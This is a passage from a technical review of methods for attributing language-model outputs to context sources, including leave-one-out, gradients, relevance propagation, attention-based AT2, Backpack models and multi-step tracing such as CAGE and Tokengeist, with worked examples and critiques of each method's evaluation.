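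The values are exact for the classifier, but they describe the language model only as well as the classifier approximates it. The formula also gives positive credit only to context tokens that are identical to the output token. This works for names and dates copied from a document, but when the answer to "Was the grant deadline in spring?" is "yes", the token "March" can't get positive credit even if the answer depended on it.

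### Scoring combinations of sources

A single number per source can't show whether two sources repeat each other or depend on each other. Interaction methods give scores to combinations as well. One way to define them is with Möbius coefficients $m(T)$, which satisfy

$$v(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} m(T)$$

for every set of sources $S$. In the grant example, each document has a coefficient of 0.85 and the pair has −0.83, since 0.05 + 0.85 + 0.85 − 0.83 = 0.92. The negative sign shows redundancy. In the height example, the single coefficients are 0 and the pair has +0.85, because the texts work only together.

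The earlier scores disagree because they include different shares of the interaction coefficient. A document's leave-one-out effect includes all of it (0.85 − 0.83 = 0.02), and its Shapley value includes half (0.85 − 0.415 = 0.435).

With 100 sentences there are 4,950 pairs and a far greater number of larger combinations, so estimating the coefficients is practical only if nearly all of them are zero. *Learning to Understand*, a 2024 paper by Kang, Erginbas and colleagues that Liaw and colleagues cite, proves that the coefficients can be recovered if interactions are few and fall at random among the sources. It seems reasonable to assume that interactions are few in many prompts, but it is harder to accept that they fall at random among search results, where several documents often repeat the same news story.

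### A number of runs that doesn't grow with the context

Liaw and colleagues themselves estimate leave-one-out effects for all the tokens in a prompt with a number of model calls that, for a given accuracy, doesn't depend on the prompt's length. They first make deletion gradual. Each token $i$ has a setting $w_i$ between 0 (present) and 1 (deleted). Every attention head multiplies the token's attention weight by $1 - w_i$ and rescales the weights so that they still add up to one. Let $\phi(w)$ be the measurement, such as the log-probability of the response. Around the full prompt, it has the Taylor expansion

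$$\phi(w) = \phi(0) + \sum_i a_i w_i + \sum_{i,j} A_{ij} w_i w_j + \dots$$

Deleting only token $i$ gives $\phi(0) + a_i + A_{ii} + \dots$, so of all the second-degree coefficients, only the diagonal of $A$ matters. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives every $a_i$ at once. Computing all of $A$ would be too expensive for a long prompt, but multiplying $A$ by a vector $g$ is cheap. The algorithm fills $g$ with independent random complex numbers that have mean 0 and average squared size 1, and then computes

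$$\bar g_i (Ag)_i = A_{ii}|g_i|^2 + \sum_{j \neq i} A_{ij}\, g_j \bar g_i$$

where the bar marks the complex conjugate. The first term on the right averages to $A_{ii}$ and the sum averages to zero. One random vector, or "sketch", therefore gives a noisy estimate for every token at the same time, and averaging several sketches reduces the noise. Complex numbers allow the same trick to work for the higher-degree terms.

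The guarantee depends on a condition called stability. Let $T^{(r)}$ be the array of all degree-$r$ coefficients, so that $T^{(1)}$ contains the $a_i$ and $T^{(2)}$ is $A$. The function is stable if, for every $B > 0$ and every $r \ge 1$,

$$\|T^{(r)}\|_F \le \frac{\alpha(B)}{B^r}$$

where the left side is the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients, and $\alpha(B)$ doesn't grow with the length of the prompt. Because this limits the total over all tokens, only about $1/\varepsilon$ tokens can have very noisy estimates. The algorithm identifies those tokens, deletes each of them for an exact result, and uses the sketches for the rest. It needs $O(\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}/\varepsilon)$ calls for errors proportional to $\varepsilon$, however long the prompt is.

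Liaw and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can need fewer calls, up to a constant factor, if it learns about the model only by requesting values and derivatives of this kind. The proof uses functions with only second-degree terms, for which finding the leave-one-out effects amounts to finding the diagonal of an unknown matrix from its products with chosen vectors. An algorithm that used the model's internal structure might still need fewer calls.

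With the large constants in the proof, an $\varepsilon$ of 1/16 and a 99% chance of success require about 19,500 calls, most of which take more computation than an ordinary run. For any prompt with fewer tokens than that, the algorithm deletes each token in turn. Constants in proofs are often larger than necessary, so the method may need far fewer calls in practice, but the guarantee has little bearing on prompts of ordinary length.

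Stability also excludes some plausible cases. At the first degree, it limits the sum of the squared $a_i$. The log-probability of a long summary that draws on every paragraph of a book could exceed this limit, since thousands of tokens might each have a sizeable effect. Redundancy also raises the error bound, which is $\varepsilon$ times $\alpha(4)$. The simplest gradual version of the grant example is $0.92 - 0.02w_1 - 0.02w_2 - 0.83w_1w_2$, for which $\alpha(4)$ must be at least 9.4. One redundant pair like this only weakens the guarantee, but if the number of pairs grows with the prompt and their effects add up, the condition fails.

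Heavy reliance on one token is another difficulty. If a head gives a token a share $s$ of its attention, the degree-$r$ term in that head's output is proportional to $s^r(1-s)$. This shrinks as fast as $4^{-r}$, the rate used in the guarantee, only if $s$ is at most a quarter. A head that copies an answer from the context may well exceed that. Stability is therefore an assumption about the prompt, though one such head doesn't prove that the whole model is unstable.

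Liaw and colleagues tested the sketches on a single prompt, using Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. The prompt had twelve short passages, and only the seventh contained the answer. They ranked the passages by gradient, measured the exact effect of deleting the seventh, and applied the sketches to the other eleven. Among those eleven, the coefficients shrank over the first four degrees, as stability requires, and the sketches were less noisy than those of an earlier technique. The experiment did not test the sketches on an influential passage. Liaw and colleagues call the experiments "extremely minimal" and note that deleting all twelve passages one by one might have been faster.

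### When only the text is available

The sketching algorithm needs derivatives from inside the model, and ContextCite and AttriBoT need the probability of a fixed response. Many commercial services return only text, which rules out all three methods. A user can still delete sentences from the context, ask again and compare the answers, but the model must generate a new answer for every deletion, and a change in wording can be mistaken for a change in content.

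In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) instead train a small substitute for the target model. They collect prompts and the target model's responses, then train a network to give low scores, or "energies", to real pairs and high scores to false ones. Some false pairs combine part of a prompt with part of the response to another prompt. Others pair the prompt with a response from a person or a different model.

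A second network, the interpreter, then learns to choose prompt sentences. If $E$ is the energy, $x_S$ the chosen sentences, $x_{\text{rest}}$ the others and $y$ the part of the response to explain, training minimises

$$E(x_S, y) - E(x_{\text{rest}}, y) + \lambda |S|$$

where $|S|$ is roughly the number of sentences chosen. The chosen sentences should fit the response, the rest should not, and the choice should be short. The middle term should help with redundancy, because leaving one of the two grant documents in the rest would keep its energy low. After training, the interpreter scores a new prompt without contacting the target model. The system has about 181 million parameters, and each target model needs its own.

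The network's accuracy depended heavily on the choice of false pairs. Rezaee and colleagues used Gemini-2.5-Flash to write 500 test cases, each with a response sentence, the prompt sentence that led to it and a distractor on the same topic. A network trained only to tell the target model's responses from other responses picked the right sentence over the distractor in 57.2% of cases, barely better than chance. Training with both kinds of false pair raised this to 95.4%.

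It is less clear that the interpreter identifies what the target model used. For responses by GPT-4o-Mini, the interpreter's top choices agreed 60% to 75% of the time with those of five language models that rated the prompt sentences, which is evidence only that its choices are plausible. On short biographies written by Llama-3.1-8B, the same measure gave 58% agreement with sentence-level leave-one-out in one direction and 26% in the other. Ties can also inflate this measure. Simple string matching agreed perfectly, in one direction, with six methods that often disagreed with each other.

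Rezaee and colleagues describe their approach as observational rather than causal. The energy network learns which prompt sentences tend to go with which response sentences, so it may attribute the response to a prompt sentence that fits it but had no effect on it. Rerunning the target model without the chosen sentences can help expose such cases.

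## Can gradients, relevance propagation or attention weights replace removal?

Someone who has the model's weights can score every source in a context without deleting anything. The software runs the model once on the full prompt and then works backwards from the output, which takes roughly as much compute as a few runs, however long the context is. The model also never has to process text with parts missing. These advantages matter only if the scores still predict what removal would do.

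### Gradients, and where they go flat

Gradient methods treat the chosen output, usually a logit $z$, as a function of the token embeddings, which are the vectors $x_i$ that represent the tokens at the bottom of the model. Backpropagation gives the derivative of $z$ with respect to every number in every embedding. Multiplying by the embedding gives the score known as gradient times input:

$$\text{score}_i = x_i^\top \frac{\partial z}{\partial x_i}$$

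This is a straight-line estimate of how far the logit would fall if $x_i$ shrank to zero.

The estimate fails where the output has levelled off. In the earlier example of a logit $f(a) = 5\min(a,1)$ with evidence of strength $a = 3$, gradient times input gives $3 \times 0 = 0$, although removal lowers the logit by 5. A prompt that states the same date three times could cause this, because no single mention makes much difference.

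Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan proposed a remedy in 2017, called integrated gradients. It averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input $x'$, such as all zeros, to the real input $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)^\top \int_0^1 \frac{\partial z}{\partial x_i}\Big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\Big)\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the path runs from 0 to 3. The slope is 5 for the first third of the path and 0 for the rest, so the average slope is 5/3 and the score is $3 \times 5/3 = 5$, which matches removal. The software approximates the average using a limited number of points, each of which takes a forward and a backward pass. With the midpoints of five equal steps, two points fall where the slope is 5, and the estimate is 6. With ten steps, it is 4.5.

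Integrated gradients has a property called completeness, which means that the scores add up to the total change from the baseline:

$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i = z(x) - z(x')$$

This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, since the integral adds up the changes along the path. Completeness fixes the total but doesn't guarantee that it is divided the way a user wants. Suppose the strengths of the two grant documents are $a$ and $b$, and the probability of the right deadline is $0.05 + 0.85a + 0.85b - 0.83ab$. With both documents fully present, the gradient for the first is $0.85 - 0.83 = 0.02$, the same as its leave-one-out effect. Along the path from neither document to both, the gradient falls steadily from 0.85 to 0.02, and its average is 0.435, the same as the Shapley value. In this example, choosing between gradient times input and integrated gradients is the same as choosing between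 the leave-one-out effect and the Shapley value.

A real model's output may not change so smoothly between "absent" and "present". Halfway along the path, the embedding of "1962" doesn't correspond to any token, so integrated gradients also depends on how the model handles inputs that never occurred in training.

### Passing credit back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation replaces the derivative with rules for sharing out credit. The logit is the total relevance at the top, and each layer divides what it receives among its inputs. The conservation rule says that nothing may appear or disappear on the way:

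$$\sum_i R_i^{(\ell)} = \sum_j R_j^{(\ell+1)}$$

In a linear layer with outputs $y_j = \sum_i w_{ij} x_i$, each input gets a share in proportion to what it added:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ij}x_i}{y_j} R_j$$

If a unit adds 6 and −1 to get 5, and its relevance is 10, its inputs get relevances of 12 and −2. If it adds 6 and −5.9 instead, the denominator is only 0.1, and the inputs get 600 and −590. To limit this, implementations usually add a small constant to the denominator, though relevance is then no longer exactly conserved.

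An activation function has one input and one output, so it can pass all of its output's relevance to its input. This treats the function as multiplying its input by the ratio of output to input. For the flat function above, the ratio is 5/3 and the score is again 5, but no path is needed to compute it.

Transformers contain other operations that don't fit these rules, and *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent set of fixes. Products are the simplest case. An attention head multiplies its attention weights by the values it moves, and both depend on the input. For $2 \times 3 = 6$, gradient times input gives each factor a score of 6, for a total of 12. Giving each factor half the relevance restores the total to 6.

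RMSNorm, the rescaling step in modern transformers, divides a vector by its root-mean-square size. Doubling the vector leaves the result the same (apart from the effect of a tiny constant in the denominator), so the gradient-times-input scores for the numbers in the vector add up to zero, as if the vector as a whole contributed nothing. Jantsch and colleagues freeze the divisor at its value for the prompt, which turns the step into an ordinary multiplication but ignores any influence a token has by changing the divisor.

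Softmax is harder to handle. The ratio rule assumes that an input of zero gives an output of zero, but if all the attention scores are zero, softmax still gives every position an equal weight. Jantsch and colleagues follow earlier work by Reduan Achtibat and colleagues and use a first-order Taylor expansion. Let $\alpha_j$ be the attention weight on token $j$, and $c_j$ the amount that the token's value would add to the target if it had all the weight. Then the head's contribution changes with the attention score $s_j$ at the rate

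$$\delta_j = \alpha_j\,(c_j - \bar c), \qquad \bar c = \sum_k \alpha_k c_k$$

With weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and contributions of 4 and 0, the average $\bar c$ is 3.6 and the two rates are 0.36 and −0.36. More attention to a token raises the head's average only if the token's contribution is above the current average. The expansion also has a constant term that belongs to no token, so some relevance is lost at each softmax. On 200 factual prompts, the loss was about 2.3% per layer, and the normalised gap between the summed scores and the logit was 0.73, against 1.01 for gradient times input. Perfect conservation would give a gap of zero, so the scores shouldn't be read as shares of the logit.

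Layer-wise Target Propagation (LTP) sends a vector backwards instead of separate relevance numbers. It starts with the target token's row of the unembedding matrix, whose dot product with the final state gives the logit. At each earlier layer, it computes an "effective target", a vector that estimates the same logit from that layer's state. A token's score is the dot product of its embedding with the effective target at the bottom. The same backward pass also scores attention heads and neurons. On SQuAD v2.0, a set of questions about short paragraphs, LTP took 129 seconds with Llama-3.1-8B. Two methods that need a separate calculation for each component took about 5,400 seconds.

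### Masking the top-scoring tokens

Jantsch and colleagues tested these scores by replacing token embeddings with zeros. Their disruption and recovery tests correspond to comprehensiveness and sufficiency, but both measure the probability the model still gives the correct next token, so a good method should score low on disruption and high on recovery. They run both tests with different numbers of tokens, compute the area under each curve, and subtract the disruption area from the recovery area. Every method keeps the same number of tokens, which avoids the flaw Huang and Chan found in soft masking.

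For Llama-3.1-8B, the totals on three datasets were as follows (higher is better). Known 1000 consists of factual statements to complete.

| Method | Known 1000 | SQuAD v2.0 | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Gradient | 10.80 | −3.27 | 0.06 |
| Gradient times input | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Mean attention | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
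| Attention rollout | 2.46 | 28.85 | 7.14 |
| LTP | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

Gradient times input did no better than random scores on two of the three datasets. Integrated gradients did clearly better, but its success depended on the model. On SQuAD with Qwen3-4B, it scored only 8.60, while mean attention scored 79.86 and LTP scored 81.93.

LTP had the best total in ten of the twelve combinations of model and dataset, which covered six models with up to 32 billion parameters. It lost to mean attention on IMDb with Llama-2-7B (26.32 against 31.85), and on Known 1000 with Qwen3-4B it lost to DePass, a method that carries each part's contribution forward through the model (15.83 against 20.50). Its lead over mean attention on SQuAD is small. LTP's advantage is clearest on the IMDb reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, where the evidence is spread over many words. Separate runs on IMDb suggest that this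 advantage comes from splitting credit between the content that heads and neurons pass on and the weights and gates that select it. An even split gave a total of 38.26, compared with 27.44 when credit went only through the content and 6.54 when it went only through the weights and gates.

None of the competing methods in these token tests deletes or masks text to compute its scores. The results therefore support choosing LTP over other fast methods, but not the claim that it matches leave-one-out or ContextCite. The nearest evidence is a test in which Jantsch and colleagues overwrote the output of each of 1,024 attention heads in turn, on 200 prompts, and measured the effect. LTP's scores had a correlation of 0.80 with these effects, and 14 heads were in the top 20 by both measures. The rank correlation over all the heads was only 0.39. They attribute this to about 900 heads with almost no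 effect, whose order is mostly noise, and that seems a fair explanation.

### Keeping the routes separate

LTP adds together all the routes by which a token reached the output. Unpack, the method that Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Every Component is a Lookup*, describe, keeps a separate score for each route. It rests on the observation that attention heads and MLP layers have the same form:

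$$\text{output} = \phi(S)\,U$$

$U$ is a set of stored values, $S$ contains a matching score for each value, and $\phi$ turns the scores into weights. In an attention head, the values come from other positions and $\phi$ is softmax. In an MLP layer, each neuron has one fixed value vector, and $\phi$ is the activation function.

Unpack traces credit backwards by repeating two steps until all the credit reaches the token embeddings. It first divides a component's credit among the values according to how much each contributed, then divides each value's share among the earlier components that raised its matching score. For example, one route in GPT-2 small runs from a repeated name through the first MLP layer into a particular head in layer 8, and Unpack also records that the information entered the head through its values. The model runs only once, but the bookkeeping grows with the square of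 the number of layers, and Chen and colleagues found that it already took much longer for a model with 6.9 billion parameters.

One test of Unpack used prompts such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", where the correct answer is "Alice". On 100 prompts with GPT-2 small, the best version of Unpack gave the correct name the highest score 97% of the time. A version that traced credit through keys alone, ignoring queries and values, did so 21% of the time. In the larger Pythia models, from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the best version always ranked the correct name first.

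Chen and colleagues recognise that this is a weak test of attribution, because the answer is itself a word in the prompt. A tool that highlighted every earlier copy of the answer would also score 100%. They compare six versions of Unpack with each other but don't check the token scores against masking or any other method. They also offer a better test, but it depends on the choice of target, which we discuss below.

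### Attention weights

Attention weights can be used as attribution scores with no extra computation. Mean attention does surprisingly well in the table, but ContextCite also tested it and found it close to the fitted scores for some models and very inaccurate for others.

An attention weight measures how much of a position's value vector a head takes, but it doesn't reflect what the vector contains. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.7 to a token whose value vector would add 0.1 to the logit at full weight, and 0.3 to a token whose value vector would add 5. The first token then contributes 0.07 and the second 1.5, so the token with less attention contributes more. Real heads often put a large weight on the first token of a prompt, whatever it is. Chen and colleagues compared value vectors with head outputs for the heads that copy the name in the "Alice" prompts. The average cosine similarity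 with the head's output was 0.08 for the value vector at the special start token and 0.93 for the one at the correct name.

In later layers, a position also holds information from other positions. In the museum prompt, the full stop after "1962" might hold the date by the middle of the model. If a head attends to the full stop, its attention weight would then be credited to the full stop, even though the information came from the year. Attention rollout is meant to correct for this by multiplying the attention matrices of successive layers, but it did worse than random scores on Known 1000. Attention weights are also never negative, so they can't show that the café sentence made "1962" less likely.

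Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, start from the observation that heads differ in how useful their weights are. They illustrate this with a question about the shortest field goal in a football match. One head of the model Phi-3.5-mini attended to the lengths of the field goals, and two others to apparently unrelated words. Their method, AT2, learns a coefficient for every head. If $A_{\ell h}(s_i)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ pays to source $s_i$, summed over the source's tokens and averaged over the tokens of the response, then

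$$\tau_i = \sum_{\ell, h} \theta_{\ell h}\, A_{\ell h}(s_i)$$

Cohen-Wang and colleagues fit the coefficients $\theta_{\ell h}$ to ablations. They run each of 2,000 training prompts 32 times with a random half of the sources hidden from all the heads, then adjust the coefficients so that the summed scores of the visible sources correlate as closely as possible with the log-odds of the response. AT2 uses the same coefficients for all later prompts to that model, whereas ContextCite fits new weights for every prompt.

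AT2 was tested with Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini on four datasets of questions and news summaries, with 400 examples from each. On both the top-5 log-probability drop and the LDS, it was about as accurate as ContextCite's procedure with many ablations per prompt, and better than average attention or gradient size. This held for Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did badly. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself, and coefficients trained on single tokens also worked for whole sentences.

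The two methods divide their costs differently:

| | ContextCite | AT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation for each model | None | About 64,000 runs |
| Each new prompt | 32 or more runs | Less than half a run |

AT2 therefore takes less compute overall after about 2,000 prompts. This makes it better suited to a company that attributes every answer from one model than to a researcher who wants to examine a few answers from several. Its low compute use also makes attribution practical as a step in answering questions. On 4,000 HotpotQA questions, keeping only the passages that AT2 scored highest improved the model's answers more than pruning with 32 ablations per prompt did.

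AT2 shows that attention weights can replace ablations if ablations are first used to learn which heads to trust. Like ContextCite, AT2 has an advantage on the LDS because it learned from random ablations. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also note that the scores omit interactions between sources.

### Why this answer rather than that one?

Attention weights are also an imperfect guide to why the software picked a particular word, because the weights at that step are the same whichever word it picks. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4. Its heads probably attend to text that is relevant to both.

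Gradient and propagation methods need an explicit target, and the target changes the answer. The following invented figures show how much each part of the first museum prompt adds to two logits:

| Part of the prompt | Added to "1962" | Added to "1985" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Museum sentence | 4.0 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Café sentence | 0.5 | 2.0 | −1.5 |
| "The museum itself opened in the year" | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0 |

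The unfinished sentence contributes most to the logit for "1962", because its next word should be a year. But it has no effect on the model's preference for "1962" over "1985", which the museum sentence explains. The café sentence's contribution changes sign between the two targets. The differences add up to 1.7, the gap between the two logits in the original example. Someone who wants to know why a model gave the wrong date should use the difference between two logits, called a contrastive target, because the reasons for writing a year don't explain why the model chose that one.

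For gradient times input, integrated gradients and LTP, the contrastive score is simply the score for one token minus the score for the other.

Using the token's probability as the target causes a different problem, because the gradients shrink as the model becomes more confident. The derivative of a probability $p$ with respect to its own logit is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 but about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99. Jantsch and colleagues use a single logit partly for this reason, but they acknowledge that it misses components that work by lowering rival tokens' logits. In their tests on the "Alice" task, restoring only LTP's top-ranked components to an otherwise blanked model raised the probability of the right name to more than 140% of its normal value. The probability fell again as they restored components that opposed the answer.

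In the better test of Unpack, Chen and colleagues use a contrastive target, asking what favours "Bob" over "Alice", and compare the scores of the two mentions of "Bob". Kevin Wang and colleagues had found that some attention heads in GPT-2 small detect the repeated name at its second mention, and that others then suppress it. Unpack gave the first mention 22.2 and the second 7.3, whereas matching words alone would have given them similar scores. In control prompts with three different names, the last name scored 23.9 as support for itself and 8.7 as support for an unrelated name, so the second "Bob" had lost nearly all the credit it would normally get for being a copy of the target. The first mention also outscored the second in all five Pythia models. Unpack seems to reflect something about how the model works, at least on a task that researchers already understood.

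### Building models that decompose exactly

All these methods approximate because transformers are nonlinear. John Hewitt and colleagues proposed a different design in 2023, the Backpack language model, whose last step is linear. Each word in the vocabulary has several fixed "sense vectors", and the model predicts the next token from a weighted sum of the sense vectors of the words so far. If $C(x_j)_\ell$ is sense $\ell$ of the word at position $j$, $A^\ell_{ij}$ its weight in the prediction at position $i$, and $e_t$ the embedding of the candidate token $t$, then

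$$z_t = \sum_\ell \sum_{j \le i} A^\ell_{ij}\; C(x_j)_\ell^\top e_t$$

Each term in the sum is the exact contribution of one sense of one word.

In the original design the weights can't be negative, so the model can ignore a sense but can't subtract it. *Differential Backpack Language Models* (Skianis, Meladianos and colleagues, 2026) computes each weight as the difference between two softmax outputs, so a source that counts against the answer can get a negative score. In the paper's example, a sentence about finance lowers the weight of the river sense of "bank" from −0.10 to −0.50 and raises the weight of the finance sense from 0.33 to 0.46.

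To test the attributions, they took 300 positions in Wikipedia text and removed the ten largest terms one at a time. In all five versions with a linear last step, the predicted and actual changes in the logit agreed to numerical precision, with a rank correlation of 1.000. When they added an MLP, which is nonlinear, after the sum, the attributions became approximate. The rank correlation fell to 0.77 for the original kind of weights and 0.82 for the differential kind, and the typical score was wrong by 48% and 44%, respectively.

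The MLP had improved the differential model's predictions only slightly, lowering perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 23.52 to 23.09. An ordinary transformer of the same size, about 70 million parameters, reached 21.09. Skianis and colleagues argue that the linear step accounts for little of this gap. The sense vectors take up parameters that the transformer uses for six more layers, and a transformer with as few layers as the Backpack reached 23.38. A gap remained between their largest models, which had 350 million parameters (19.96 against 18.02). These results don't show how a Backpack would compare at the size of a modern assistant.

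The perfect correlation is also unsurprising, because removing a term from a sum changes the sum by that term if the other terms stay fixed. But the weights $A^\ell_{ij}$ come from an ordinary transformer inside the model, which processes the whole context. In the museum prompt, a Backpack could show exactly how much the token "1962" added to the logit, but "museum" might be the reason that "1962" got a large weight and "1985" a small one. Deleting "museum" would change the weights, and measuring that change still takes another run of the model.

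## How is influence traced through text the model wrote itself?

Suppose we prompt a model with "The Tarrow Museum opened in 1962. Its café opened 23 years later" and ask when the café opened. The model first writes "1962 plus 23 is 1985" and then "The café opened in 1985." If we delete the museum's opening date from the prompt but keep the calculation, the model will probably still write "1985" in the last sentence, because the year is already in its own text. The date's leave-one-out effect on that sentence is therefore close to zero, even though the model needed the date to do the sum.

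That score correctly measures the date's direct effect, with the calculation held fixed. The total effect also includes the date's influence through the calculation. One way to measure it is to delete the date and have the model write everything again, but the new response may differ in wording and length, which makes it hard to compare with the original. Most tracing methods instead keep the original text and combine many direct effects.

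Cohen-Wang and colleagues, who developed AT2, proposed a task called thought attribution that covers one such step. Reasoning models write a series of "thoughts" before they respond, and the task is to find the thoughts that influenced a statement in the response. The researchers tested AT2 on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, with questions about passages of text and about opinions on global issues. AT2 did better than average attention and gradients, and about as well as methods that use many ablations per prompt. In the museum example, a good thought attribution would pick out the calculation, but someone would still have to find out where 1962 and 23 came from.

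### Adding up the paths

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) presents CAGE, a method for tracing influence through text the model wrote itself. CAGE builds a graph whose nodes are the sentences of the prompt and the response, rather than features inside the model. An ordinary attribution method, such as deletion or integrated gradients, scores the direct effect of each sentence on every later generated sentence. CAGE sets negative scores to zero, then scales the rest so that the weights leading into each generated sentence add up to one.

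The smallest useful graph has three nodes. Treat the two facts in the prompt as one source, and suppose that its direct effect on the last sentence is 1, while the calculation's is 4. The weights are then 0.2 and 0.8. The calculation has only one possible source, so the weight from the facts to the calculation is 1. The influence along a path is the product of its weights, and a source's score is the sum over all its paths:

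$$0.2 + 0.8 \times 1 = 1$$

Suppose the prompt also contains an irrelevant sentence, "The gift shop opened in 1990," which has a direct effect of 1 on the last sentence and −1 on the calculation. The weights into the last sentence become 1/6 for the facts, 1/6 for the gift shop and 4/6 for the calculation. The −1 is set to zero, so the facts receive all of the calculation's 4/6. The facts now score $1/6 + 4/6 = 5/6$ and the gift shop scores 1/6, even though their direct effects on the last sentence are equal.

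For a longer response, let $A_{ij}$ be the weight from sentence $j$ to sentence $i$. Then

$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

gives the total influence of every sentence on every later one. $A^2$ adds up the paths with two steps, $A^3$ those with three, and so on. The series ends because influence only runs forward through the text.

CAGE divides credit among the prompt sentences but doesn't measure how much credit there is. In the three-node graph, the facts score 1 whatever the original numbers were. If the model had known the café's date from training, the facts might have had an effect of only 0.01 on the calculation, but the division would still have turned that into a weight of 1.

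Setting negative scores to zero also loses information, such as the fact that the gift-shop sentence made the calculation less likely. Walker and Ewetz do this because multiplying negative scores flips the sign from step to step, and products of large scores grow quickly (direct effects of 4 and 6 would give a path a score of 24). *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the signs. It masks the context and splits the resulting change in the response's log-probability among the tokens, so a token can count against the response. On one model, DeltaTrace's recall of text planted in long prompts was 5.67 to 24.33 percentage points higher than that of FlashTrace, which follows credit back through generated tokens for a limited number of steps, according to *Tracing the Evidence* (2026). Finding planted text doesn't show whether the negative scores are right, however.

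Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with the usual practice of adding up the prompt's direct effects on the chosen output. They replaced prompt sentences with end-of-text tokens, starting with the highest-scoring sentences, and measured how quickly the probability of the original output fell. CAGE did better in all 40 comparisons on MorehopQA, a set of multi-step questions, and Facts, in which the model repeats some of the claims in a list. The average improvement was 11% and the largest was 30%. CAGE also did better in all 40 comparisons on mathematics word problems, by 16% on average and 37% at most.

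The comparisons share prompts and models, so 40 wins are much weaker evidence than 40 wins in separate experiments would be. Some margins are negligible, such as 0.184 against 0.185. Still, CAGE did better with all five underlying attribution methods, which suggests that direct scores miss influence that passes through the model's own text.

A second test on the mathematics problems used distractors that read "Unrelated sentence." It counted how many of the original sentences received between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the credit. CAGE did better in 17 of 20 comparisons, with an average gain of 40% and a maximum of 134%. This test measures plausibility, although the paper's abstract presents the 40% as a gain in faithfulness. The test assumes that each original sentence should matter about equally, but a model may depend on one much more than another.

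Setting negative values to zero and normalising clearly helped when the underlying method was deletion. On 100 MorehopQA questions, the area under the probability curve (lower is better) was 0.186 with both rules and 0.214 with neither. When the underlying method was attention multiplied by integrated gradients, dropping the normalisation gave a slightly better result (0.346 against 0.351), so the paper's claim that relaxing either rule consistently hurts is too strong.

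*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) fits an explicit causal model to the parts of a single chain of thought. The method needs only the language model's probabilities, and the number of runs grows in proportion to the number of parts. In perturbation tests with four reasoning models, its scores were more faithful than those of the alternatives.

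### Following a claim back through a conversation

An assistant that uses tools may repeat a fact several times before acting on it. Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026), in *Tokengeist*, describe an airline assistant that tells a customer in turn 28 that travel insurance will provide a full refund. The claim goes back to turn 24, where the assistant decided the customer was eligible. It based this on the health reason the customer gave in turn 23 and an insurance record from turn 9, which it had looked up with the user ID from turn 3. A single pass of attribution gave the highest score to turn 27, a tool result that confirmed the cancellation but contained nothing about insurance.

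Tokengeist applies an ordinary attribution method repeatedly. It scores every earlier sentence for its influence on the claim, gives each turn the score of its best sentence, and keeps the top three turns. What it does next depends on who wrote the turn:

- If a user or the system prompt supplied the text, the search stops there.
- If the assistant wrote it, Tokengeist treats that whole turn as the new target and scores everything before it.
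- If it is a tool result, Tokengeist moves to the assistant turn that called the tool, without computing a score, and continues from there.

Tokengeist searches at most eight steps back, then drops any link whose score is less than 85% of that of the strongest link from the same turn. Unlike CAGE, it doesn't multiply scores along a path. It produces a map of which turns depend on which.

Tang and colleagues built a benchmark of 3,970 claims from 685 conversations. The source recall and link F1 figures are averages over four models, with average attention as the scoring method. Source recall is the percentage of the original sources that the method found. Link F1 combines the percentage of true links found with the percentage of reported links that are true.

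| | ConFETTI, link F1 | TauBench, link F1 | ConFETTI, source recall | TauBench, source recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 38.4 | 18.8 | 33.7 | 15.4 |
| One pass plus the tool rule | 56.7 | 30.4 | 52.0 | 16.2 |
| Tokengeist | 70.3 | 52.5 | 91.9 | 86.9 |

The tool rule accounts for more than half of the improvement in links on ConFETTI, which has shorter chains. It hardly affects source recall on TauBench, so nearly all of the improvement in recall there comes from repeating the attribution. Repeating it helped most with claims that depended on several steps or several sources. A single pass did well when the source was only one step away.

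Long conversations may also be hard to trace simply because the source is far away. On ConFETTI, a single pass found 65.0% of the sources that were one step back and within four turns. It found 29.9% of those two or three steps back and within four turns, and 31.8% of those one step back but at least ten turns away. Tokengeist found at least 90% of the sources in each of these three groups. For the single pass, distance therefore seems to matter about as much as extra steps. Tang and colleagues put more weight on the steps, but their most striking figures are for sources four or more steps back, which they say are too rare at close range to interpret.

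ContextCite did poorly in a single pass, with a source recall of about 41% for one of the models on ConFETTI. Tang and colleagues used 64 ablations per claim, but the median conversation had 77 sentences, so the regression had more unknowns than observations and gave most sentences a score of zero. The shortage of ablations can't be the whole explanation, since ContextCite was designed for such cases and had worked with 32 ablations on 98 sentences. The low scores may also reflect a direct effect that really is small. Once the assistant has copied a user ID into a tool call, deleting the user's original message may change very little. With recursion, ContextCite's source recall rose to about 85%, but each claim took 23 seconds, compared with 0.6 seconds for average attention.

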